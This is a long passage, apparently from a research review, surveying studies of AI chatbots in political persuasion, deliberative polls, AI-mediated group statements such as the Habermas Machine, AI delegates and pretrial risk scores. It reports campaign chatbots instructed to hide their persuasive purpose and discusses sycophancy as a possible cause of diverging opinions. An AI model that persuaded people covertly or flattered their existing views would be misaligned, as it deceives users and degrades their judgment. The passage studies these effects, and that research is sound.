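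People may also examine an AI's case less closely than a person's. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many assumed that an AI's position was fixed and saw no point in trying to change it. Someone who gives way for that reason hasn't responded to a better argument. The finding may not extend to every subject, because Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that people discussing conspiracy beliefs were persuaded to a similar degree whether they believed they were talking to an AI or a person.

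### Warnings and disclosure

If the problem is that people mistake a one-sided selection for a fair sample, warning them should help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short warning on 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that developers or others can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate people, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then talked with a chatbot that tried to change their view on housing or one of fifteen other political topics.

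The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48 percent and did not significantly lower their trust in AI generally. Also telling them which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference, so knowing that it might be partisan seems to be enough.

Merely telling people that they are talking to an AI has much less effect. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and 13.1 among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. It rose by only 6.3 among those who also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included the position to argue for and an order to hide its purpose.

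The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98 percent of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5 percent of those who had seen no label falsely remembered one. People who saw the instructions reported arguing back more, which suggests they examined the case more closely. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties for the campaign.

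By contrast, warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in a chatbot but barely changed its influence on how they saw their own quarrels. This may be because people have little reason to look for faults in a case for their own side, whereas a political persuader usually argues against their views. A warning about persuasion also didn't detectably reduce the effect of the conspiracy dialogues, perhaps because the evidence in them held up under scrutiny. If so, people were discounting weak cases more than strong ones, as good judges should. But the studies differed in too many other ways to establish this.

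A warning that halves a chatbot's influence improves judgment only if it leads people to discount the claims they should. Orchinik and Rand always used a chatbot that argued one side, so they could not test whether the warning would also make people ignore a balanced and accurate one, and they leave that question for further research. A label may also become less effective as people see it repeatedly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the chatbot's operator reports, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A campaign that instructs its chatbot to hide its purpose has little reason to disclose that purpose honestly.

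## Comparing opinion change after chatbot conversations with deliberative polls

People also change their political opinions after talking to chatbots that were not instructed to persuade them. When a policy question has no agreed right answer, it is hard to say whether the change is an improvement. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing the change with the one that follows a deliberative poll on the same policy.

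### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what people would think about an issue if they had thought it through. Ordinary polls record people's opinions even if they have barely considered the issue. In a deliberative poll, randomly chosen participants answer a survey, receive a briefing, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. They then answer the same survey again in private.

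*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberative poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters spent a long weekend at a Dallas hotel discussing 47 proposals on the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. Democrats and Republicans were sharply divided on 26 of the proposals, and their average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of those. A control group of 844 people, who were surveyed but did not attend, hardly changed their views.

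One proposal was for the government to give every newborn a bond that would grow in value until the child turned 18. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), Democrats' average support fell from 6.8 to 3.5 and Republicans' from 2.7 to 1.4. Both parties ended up opposed on average, and the gap between them narrowed from 4.1 points to 2.2.

A liberal and a conservative may never agree on whether a good chatbot would increase or decrease support for this bond. Hewitt and colleagues think they could agree that balanced discussion among people with different views is a fair way to change minds. Such discussion exposes people to facts and objections they would otherwise miss, and those who change their minds do so mainly because of reasons they accept. Using this procedure as the standard means nobody has to draw up a list of correct opinions.

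### Sixty-five proposals and six models

The experiment used 65 proposals from four US deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Three America in One Room polls supplied 29 proposals on taxes, benefits, energy and voting. The other 36, about how AI chatbots should behave, came from the 2023 Meta Community Forum, which was run with the technology company Meta. The researchers left out subjects such as immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll.

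Each of the 4,088 American participants rated the proposals on one of twelve topics, talked to a chatbot, and rated them again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their assigned topic, for ten minutes on average, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. In the policy conversations, the model's only standing instruction was not to reveal its name or maker.

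For each proposal, the researchers subtracted the average rating before the conversation from the average rating afterwards. They then tested whether proposals that gained more support after the chatbot conversations also tended to gain more in the earlier deliberative poll. The invented numbers below illustrate what readers can and can't learn from such an association.

| Proposal | Shift in the deliberative poll | Shift after chatbot conversations |
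|---|---|---|
| A | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| B | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| C | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| D | −1.5 | −0.4 |

The two columns are almost perfectly correlated, but on average the chatbots moved opinion less than half as far as the deliberative polls did, and they moved it in the opposite direction on proposal C.

In the real data, the association was statistically significant for both the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and the Meta proposals (p = 0.01). If the two sets of shifts were unrelated, associations at least this strong would occur by chance in about 2 of 100 experiments for the first set of proposals and 1 of 100 for the second. The association also held within subgroups defined by party or by initial opinion. The travel group had no significant association for either set of proposals (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

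Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the policies, rather than merely using a chatbot, produced the association. They are probably right, but the travel group was only a third as large as the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and a weak association could have gone undetected. A direct test of whether the association was stronger in the discussion group would be more convincing.

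The six models' effects did not clearly differ. They differed on one topic, US emissions targets (p = 0.01), but not after correcting for the twelve topics tested. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. But participants did rate the models differently. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most of these measures.

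### Spread of opinion and the gap between parties

The chatbot conversations resembled the deliberative polls less closely in how they affected disagreement. Hewitt and colleagues measured the spread of opinion as the standard deviation of people's ratings of each proposal. The spread fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls, but after the chatbot conversations it rose by 0.11 for the America in One Room proposals and 0.10 for the Meta proposals. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02) but did not change detectably after the chatbot conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71).

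The spread of people's ratings rose significantly after the policy conversations, but this rise did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). It is therefore uncertain whether talking about policy with a chatbot makes people's views diverge, though the results more strongly support the conclusion that it did not bring their views closer together.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason. If a chatbot makes supporters of a proposal more supportive and opponents more opposed, opinions spread out while the average stays the same. They did not test this explanation, and there are others. People in a deliberative poll all read the same briefing and hear from people who disagree with them, whereas each chatbot user asks different questions and learns different facts. That could spread opinions out even if the chatbot were not sycophantic.

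Changes in the spread of opinion are hard to interpret. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums, using participants from all the countries involved. In 2023, the variance of opinion (the square of the standard deviation) on the typical question fell by 9.3 percent among people who deliberated and by 5.8 percent among people who only answered the survey twice. Much of the apparent narrowing in a deliberative poll may therefore come from asking people the same questions again. In the 2022 forum, deliberation increased the spread on 28 of 71 questions.

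A narrower spread also doesn't show that anyone reconsidered. Everyone might have drifted towards the middle to fit in. Goyal and colleagues therefore checked whether people changed places with one another. Suppose Ana supports a proposal more than Ben does before the discussion. Their measure, Kendall's τ, takes every such pair of people and calculates

τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) / all pairs

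If everyone moves halfway to the middle, τ is still 1 because their order hasn't changed. On the typical question in the 2023 forum, τ was 0.327 among deliberators and 0.385 among people who only took the surveys, so about 66 and 69 percent of pairs, respectively, kept their order. The difference is small, but the order changed more among deliberators on 41 of the 44 questions.

Careless answers also change the order of people's opinions relative to one another, so the comparison group matters. Applying this measure to the chatbot conversations could help test the sycophancy explanation, because a chatbot that only pushed people further in the direction they already leaned would leave most of them in the same order.

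### Whether the deliberative poll is a good standard

If a deliberative poll is biased, a chatbot with the same bias would still compare well with it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no one can choose the content of briefing materials from a neutral position. In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) looked for signs of bias in the significant opinion changes that earlier deliberative polls had produced on 65 survey statements. Opinion had not moved consistently to the left or right, but it had moved somewhat towards cosmopolitan positions, which favour cooperation across borders. There were weaker signs of a move towards egalitarian and collectivist positions.

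This drift could come from bias in the process, or from people learning something true about how countries depend on one another. The evidence is also weak, because the sample was small and left out every statement on which opinion had not changed significantly. Results from the 2019 poll were mixed, with opinion moving left on four of the five issue areas but right on the economy.

Another worry is that small groups pressure people into agreement or let socially advantaged members dominate. *Deliberative Distortions* examined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 deliberative polls and found no routine or strong tendency for groups to become more uniform, move to extremes or adopt the views of their socially advantaged members. This is reassuring about the discussions, but it can't show that the briefings were fair.

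The changes also fade. Fishkin and colleagues scored the 2019 participants' opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back at 4.01 ten months later. Compared with the control group, the weekend seemed to have no lasting effect on participants' policy opinions, although their voting still differed a year later. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this does not undermine the method, because its purpose is to learn what the public thinks while the arguments are fresh. That is a good answer for a government seeking advice, but it is less reassuring if the poll is a model for influencing individuals, since people who return to their old opinions may have forgotten good reasons or never have been fully convinced.

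Even if opinion change in deliberative polls is a sound standard, a chatbot can match it without helping anyone deliberate. A slanted campaign against the newborn bond, for example, would have lowered support for it too. The models may also have been trained on the polls' published briefings and results. If so, they could have repeated the arguments that persuaded participants in Dallas without weighing them.

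It isn't entirely clear why people change their minds in deliberative polls either. Goyal and colleagues used language models to code 6,232 statements from a 2021 event involving 38 US colleges and universities. Groups whose members spoke more favourably about a proposal moved further towards supporting it, and so did their members who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes, but not when they raised new ideas. Goyal and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people take up well-reasoned arguments. But anecdotes can be vivid but unrepresentative, and some people may have followed the group.

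Another weakness is that six of the twelve topics, and more than half of the proposals, concern chatbots themselves. One proposal would let chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them, and the companies that make the models have a stake in that question. The travel conversations show that using a chatbot does not by itself explain the results, but they can't show whether a chatbot discusses rules for chatbots fairly. The significant result for the political proposals is therefore the more useful one for judging whether chatbots help people with politics.

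Hewitt and colleagues do not want developers to train models to match deliberative polls, partly because a chatbot might sometimes be a better influence on people than a poll. Their comparison is most useful as a warning sign. If a model moves opinion sharply in the opposite direction from a poll, someone should find out why, especially if the change would benefit the model's maker.

### Chatbots that speak for a party

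People at the 2019 poll also came to like their opponents more. On a scale from 0 to 100, the warmth that each party's supporters felt towards the other rose by 13 or 14 points. Someone alone with a chatbot meets no opponents, but researchers can instruct the chatbot to play one.

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each choose an issue and state their view on it. A chatbot then presented itself as a member of their own party or the other party, and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers measured partisan hostility as a person's warmth towards their own party minus their warmth towards the other. This difference averaged 47.5 points at the start.

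Compared with talking to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, talking to one from the other party that agreed with them reduced the gap in people's warmth towards the two parties by 5.3 points, mostly because they warmed to the other party. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed reduced the gap by 3.1 points, but mostly because people felt colder towards their own party. This counts as less polarization on this measure, even though people did not become fonder of the other party. A chatbot from the other party that disagreed reduced the gap by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared when the researchers included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

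People's own positions on the issues did not change detectably. When 1,627 participants answered again at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared. The surprising conversations also left people less satisfied and less trusting of AI than conversations with a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, so few people might seek out the surprising ones.

A chatbot that takes unexpected positions for its party could make people's impressions of their opponents less accurate. If a Republican chatbot agrees with a Democrat about abortion, the Democrat may conclude that the parties are closer on the issue than they are. The experiment did not compare people's impressions with what party members think.

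In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had people talk to chatbots instructed to answer as a typical member of the other party. In one of the five studies, 500 people estimated the other party's attitudes to environmentally friendly products on a five-point scale. After a ten-minute conversation, their estimates were 0.39 points more accurate on average. The Republican chatbot was less favorable to these products than real Republicans, scoring 3.1 compared with their average of 3.7, but Democrats' initial guesses had been further off. This is direct evidence of better-informed judgment about opponents, though the study had no control group.

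The warmth also faded in another of the studies, in which 1,104 Democrats talked for five minutes with either a Republican chatbot or one that debated whether cats or dogs are better. Those who talked to the Republican chatbot felt 9.8 points warmer towards Republicans immediately afterwards, but only 1.0 point warmer a week later, a difference that could be due to chance.

Lira Luttges and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could make people more willing to talk to a real opponent. They asked 1,069 people to choose between three minutes of conversation with a member of the other party and three minutes of reflecting on their own death. Sixty-seven percent of those who had just discussed immigration with a chatbot from the other party chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent of those who had discussed cats and dogs.

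## AI mediation of group deliberation

In most of the experiments so far, each person talked alone with a chatbot. An AI system can also mediate between people, by drafting a position for a group or helping its members talk to one another. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built and named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who grounded democracy in free public argument. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the UK.

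### How the Habermas Machine works

The participants worked online in groups of about five and never spoke to one another. Each group spent about an hour on three policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

For each question, members had five minutes to write down their opinion in private. A language model then drafted 16 candidate group statements, meant to express what the members had in common. A second, smaller model used each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the 16 drafts. The machine counted these predicted rankings as votes and kept the winner. It repeated this process so that members had several statements to rank for themselves.

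Each member then wrote a private critique of the group's favourite statement. The machine drafted revised statements from the opinions and critiques, held another simulated vote, and gave the members the results to rank. Finally, they chose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The second model had learned from the rankings of earlier participants. It gives each statement a score r for each member, and the probability that the member prefers statement X to statement Y is

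P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_X − r_Y))

If X scores one point higher than Y, for example, the member has a 73 percent chance of preferring it.

### A vote with five members and three statements

Suppose the machine has only three drafts about the voting age. Statement A would lower it to 16 for all elections. Statement B would lower it for local elections and review the results. Statement C would keep it at 18 and add politics lessons in schools. The model predicts these rankings:

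| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy and Bilal | A | B | C |
| Carol | B | A | C |
| Dev and Ed | C | B | A |

B wins even though it has the fewest first choices. The machine uses the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. Carol, Dev and Ed prefer B to A, and Amy, Bilal and Carol prefer B to C, so B beats both A and C by three votes to two.

The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. If the machine had written two versions of A and counted only first choices, Amy and Bilal might have picked different versions, which would have let C win with two votes.

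The result depends on the model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicted that Carol prefers B to A, then A should have beaten each rival by three votes to two. The members' own ranking can correct the mistake only if A is among the statements they see.

The result also depends on participants' honesty. Suppose Amy and Bilal write opinions so hostile to compromise that the model ranks B last for both of them. C now beats B by four to one, B still beats A by three to two, and A still beats C by three to two. To resolve this cycle, the Schulze method compares chains of wins and judges each chain by its narrowest win. B's only chain to C runs through A, with three votes at each step, so it is weaker than C's direct four-vote win over B. B therefore drops out and A and C tie, which gives A an even chance of winning when it would otherwise have lost.

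Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who designed the machine, acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that it assumes people give their sincere opinions and that some users may learn to manipulate it with practice.

### Results about the statements

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. Mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the mediator's 44 percent. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), which helped it, but members still agreed more with its statements than with the mediators' after the researchers controlled for length.

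Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. They did not rate them detectably fairer as summaries or more likely to include the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs, and this experiment had no critique stage, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional who could bring the group a second draft.

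Members' critiques improved the group statements. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put effort into it, so a further experiment with 245 people tested this explanation. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. Members ranked those statements higher than the ones written without critiques.

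The researchers also estimated how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions. They used a program that turns text into numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". On average, 29 percent of a group's members were in the minority, and the original statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, probably because the first draft suited the majority, so more of the useful objections came from the minority.

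This is encouraging, but the measure is rough. The program's placement of opinions on the line correlated at 0.64 with the positions their writers reported, so it misplaced a fair number of people. It also can't detect whether a statement includes the minority's best argument or only a softer version of the majority's conclusion.

### Results about the participants' own views

A good statement does not necessarily improve anyone's judgment, since a skilled writer can find wording that five people will endorse without thinking harder. Evidence about the participants themselves comes from the positions they reported before and after the session.

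The researchers measured group agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side. A group split three to two scores 20, one split four to one scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. In the three main experiments, the score rose by about eight points on average, as it would if one member joined the majority in every fifth group. In the first experiment, the share of cases in which all members were on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

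Reading other people's opinions was not enough to bring groups together. In a separate experiment, 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change. But they also didn't write critiques, so some of the difference may come from the extra thinking that critiques require. The machine may not be essential to the effect, since an exploratory analysis found that views also converged in rounds where members preferred the human mediator's statement.

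Judging by their own accounts, many participants found better words for a view they already had. In 60.3 percent of their reports, they said their view had not changed, and in 30.1 percent they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet 66.6 percent of the time, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. Therefore, in at least 27 percent of cases, participants reported no change but still preferred the group's wording.

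People moved towards the majority more often than away from it, even though the revised statements gave minorities extra weight. When a group began divided, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. Groups that saw more statements leaning towards the majority did not move further in that direction, so seeing the majority view repeated probably doesn't explain the shift. Members may have found the majority's reasons better, or they may have wanted to fit in once they could see where the group stood.

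The researchers then recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects, and held three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But everyone used the machine, so the researchers couldn't measure how much opinion would have changed without it.

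None of these measures shows that people judged the questions better. Unlike a deliberative poll, the sessions had no briefing or experts, and the machine does not check facts. If all five members believe the same false statistic about prisons, the machine can include it in a statement they all endorse.

### Whether this counts as deliberation

The ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that AI mediation does not improve people's moral and political judgment. He imagines citizens sitting in separate pods and making policy by exchanging text with a machine. They could all endorse its statements without answering an objection from another person. He also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they think the machine that wrote it is neutral.

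A related criticism is that the Habermas Machine is misnamed. In Habermas's theory, people who argue in good faith have to assume that reasons could bring them to agree. That assumption governs how they argue, and any agreement they reach matters because the better argument produced it. The machine is instead designed to find the wording most likely to produce agreement. A vague sentence can meet that goal because each member reads his own opinion into it, even if no member has persuaded another.

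The designers reply in their 2026 essay that common ground does not have to mean consensus. It can consist of claims that people accept for the purposes of a discussion without deeply believing them, and a statement could record agreement on one point and disagreement on another. People remain free to reject what the machine proposes. This reasonably answers the charge that the machine forces consensus, but it is less convincing for the version they tested. That version learned from people's endorsements, so it would set out a disagreement clearly only if members tended to like such statements. Tessler and colleagues themselves warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland statements.

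Other critics object mainly that the members never meet. *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* (2026), from DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on citizens' assemblies, says one would be "hard-pressed to call it deliberation at all". It points to the Irish Citizens' Assembly on abortion, where testimony from people the law had affected was among the most consequential moments. Five paragraphs merged into one could hardly have the same force. Sætra adds that the 2024 experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other more.

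The designers see some advantages in keeping participants apart. Someone who writes in private can't be shouted down, and may admit to a view she would hide in a room full of strangers. In surveys after the sessions, participants said they had usually influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Tessler and colleagues accept that people build less trust and empathy when kept apart, and they consider it an open question how much people need these to produce a good proposal and stick to it. The answer probably depends on the task. Neighbours choosing opening hours for a park may need only a fair draft, whereas people divided over abortion may need to hear from someone on the other side before they take her reasons seriously.

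### Whether civic skills would weaken

DemocracyNext is more concerned with what people can do after an assembly ends. It argues that seven "deliberative muscles" weaken without use: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. This extends Vallor's worry about moral deskilling from individuals to groups.

The paper borrows a test from the scientist David Krakauer. A tool complements a skill if people keep the skill when the tool is taken away, as people who practice with an abacus can still do mental arithmetic without one. It competes with the skill if people are worse at it once the tool is gone. DemNext says the Habermas Machine competes because it takes over the group's work of facing disagreement and making sense of it. One facilitator said that sorting ideas into themes was "the heart of the process" and that handing it to someone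 else would make the product worse.

This is plausible but mostly untested. DemocracyNext acknowledges that few tools have undergone Krakauer's test, so it has to infer how each would probably do. The closest evidence it cites is a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, in which people who had used AI for ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks did worse once they lost access to it. That result may not apply to group deliberation, because solving mathematics problems is not much like debating asylum policy.

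Members of the experimental groups also wrote out their positions with reasons, criticized a draft and compared alternatives, which many citizens rarely do. But they got no practice in listening to an opponent and replying. That is a real loss for someone who would otherwise have spent several weekends in a citizens' assembly, though an hour-long AI session may be a small gain for someone who would otherwise have done nothing.

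The designers suggest uses that leave more of the work to people. Before a group meets, an AI system could help members learn about the topic and ask them questions that make them state their views more clearly. A human facilitator could have the machine write a first draft, then edit the draft before showing it to the group.

### An assistant that rewords messages

Some AI tools assist a conversation between people but leave the arguments to them. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) paired Americans who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on the language model GPT-3. The assistant occasionally held back a message she had written and suggested three rewordings. One restated the partner's point to show that she had understood it, one acknowledged that the partner's view was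 legitimate, and one was more polite. She could send any of them, edit them, or keep her own words.

The 1,574 participants accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. When the assistant had intervened at least once, the partners of people who used it rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for respect and understanding. They also scored about 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", meaning readiness to respect opponents' views and let them argue their case. This gain reached about 6 points after four or more suggestions. The users' own democratic reciprocity rose by a similar amount, but they did not rate their conversations higher.

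Participants' policy views changed no more than in chats without AI assistance. Argyle and colleagues welcome this because they wanted to improve conversations without steering anyone's opinions. The results may show slightly better judgment about opponents, since someone who grants that the other side has a case is more likely to listen to it, but they do not show better judgment about guns. The effect on attitudes toward opponents had disappeared at a follow-up nearly three months later.

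The partner may also have been responding warmly to GPT-3's wording. If she felt understood because of a sentence the assistant wrote, she has learned little about how well the user listens. The user saw her own message beside a more considerate version and might learn to write that way herself. DemNext objects to tools that automatically soften harsh language, because people in an assembly need to learn to tolerate friction. That objection is weaker when the writer sees the alternatives and makes the choice herself.

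### Use in real assemblies

The Habermas Machine has run only in experiments. In actual assemblies and consultations, organisers have mostly used AI to translate, transcribe and summarise. A 40-person citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, deliberated in seven languages using a tool called Dembrane. At the end of the day, each participant received a facilitator-checked summary in their own language. DemNext approves of this use because it gave participants a common starting point that they could question and revise.

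Assembly members in Japan have used an app called Cartographer after hearing from an expert. Each member privately works out what she thinks and what she doesn't yet understand, and everyone at the table then looks at the results together before the discussion starts. This may stop the most confident speaker from setting the agenda. Aoyama, one of the app's developers, has warned that such a tool can produce "ventriloquism with good UX", giving people a coherent view that they mistake for their own.

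Governments have also used AI to process far more comments than an assembly could produce. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used it on more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use question, and that California's Engaged California programme used it in a consultation on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires.

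Mistakes in a summary are harder to catch at this scale. Forty people who spent the day together can tell whether a summary left out the main argument, but no resident of Fort Collins is likely to read 4,000 responses to check one. Weinberg warns that summaries tend to understate disagreement and omit unusual views. If 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan raise its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may group them under a heading such as "community impact". An official who relies on that summary would judge the plan without knowing about the problem.

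The designers of the Habermas Machine propose using it with large groups in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would seek common ground within each table, then among ten tables at a time, then among the ten resulting clusters. Residents could check their own table's statement against what they had written, but would find it harder to notice which points were dropped at later stages.

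### Who would take part

Tessler and colleagues paid the participants in their experiments, but real deliberation depends on people choosing to take part. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) found that some people are less willing to do so when told that AI is involved. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch showed 1,850 German adults short descriptions of tasks such as summarising arguments or checking facts, and varied at random whether an AI system or a human did the work. When humans did it, 47.4 percent were willing to take part, compared with 40.0 percent when AI did. The share who expected a good-quality discussion was 56.9 percent with humans and 47.5 percent with AI.

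Of the 761 people who showed no interest in at least one of the AI versions, 45 percent gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13 percent said they preferred dealing with people. Respondents only read descriptions. Some might change their minds after trying such a system, as readers of AI moral advice seem to do, but they would first have to agree to take part.

The penalty was larger among people who saw greater risks in AI and smaller among those who saw more benefits. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide". It could distort the results even if the mediator were fair, because the mediator's statements can reflect only the views of people who take part. An AI-run assembly on the regulation of AI would be an especially poor guide to public opinion.

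### AI delegates

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a more radical approach, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, so that people do not have to attend. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she has set, it joins discussions by itself if it judges that it knows enough about her to speak for her. In each discussion it writes an opinion in her name, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The website then applies the Schulze method to the rankings to select the winning statement.

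The agents tended to sound alike. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within each discussion, with 1 as the highest score. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the specific topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The models may have filled gaps in their notes with their own default answers. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views.

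The winning statements illustrate the designers' worry about blandness. Low and colleagues used AI models as judges to compare ten ways of producing a group statement. The website's own method produced the statements that best represented the agents' opinions, but the two judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 but represented the opinions less well, so a group that wants wide endorsement may have to accept a vaguer statement.

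Users can correct anything their agent has written, and the website emails them an action to review each week. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions or may not have read them. If a user never reads what her agent wrote, the group receives an opinion in her name, but she has neither deferred to the agent's judgment nor learned from it.

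Low and colleagues say that a user might still change her mind after reading the winning statement, but that their website can't yet detect this. DemNext objects that delegates give people no chance to use any of the seven skills. An agent could be more useful if, before voting, it told its user the strongest objection it had encountered and asked for a response.

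## Algorithmic risk scores in judges' bail and sentencing decisions

Courts took advice from algorithms long before voters or deliberating groups did. Kentucky has used a formula to assess arrested people since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). Such tools are much simpler than chatbots, but they inform decisions that can put someone in jail, and researchers can use court records to see what happened afterward.

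### What a risk score leaves to the judge

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. Most are the sum of points on a checklist. On the checklist Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013, a defendant got 7 points for having another case pending and 2 points each for a previous misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and less than a year living in the area. A defendant with only these four risk factors scored 13, the highest score that still counted as moderate risk. One more point, for having no verified means of support, would have made the defendant high risk. Judges saw the risk category but not the score.

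Even with a perfectly accurate score, a judge would still have to decide what to do. Suppose 30 in 100 people with a given score would commit a new crime if released. If a judge demands bail from all 100 and none can pay, 70 people who would not have committed a new crime will stay in jail. McKay describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay $7,500. People can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and they are more likely to plead guilty while they are held there.

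The choice can be written as a formula. Let p be the chance that the person will offend if released, and let ℓ be the harm of an unnecessary bail demand divided by the harm of releasing someone who then offends. If nothing else matters, the judge should demand bail when p is greater than (1 − p)ℓ, which is the same as

p > ℓ / (1 + ℓ)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the judge should demand bail when the risk is above 50 percent. If unnecessary bail is three times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold rises to 75 percent, and if it is a third as bad, the threshold falls to 25 percent. The man with a 30 percent risk would face bail only in the last case. Crime statistics can help estimate the risk, but how bad one mistake is compared with the other is a moral question.

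Many tools also recommend a decision, using a threshold that someone has already chosen. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that people usually call both the prediction and the recommendation "the algorithm," although the same prediction could support many different recommendations.

### The trial in Dane County

The best evidence on whether a score helps judges comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, which tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of committing a new crime, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these scores with local policy and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, a written promise to return to court.

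In the trial described by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and record.

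The first 1,891 cases showed little overall effect from the PSA. The judge gave signature bonds to 705 of the 943 people in the group without the PSA and 705 of the 948 in the group with it. The PSA may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

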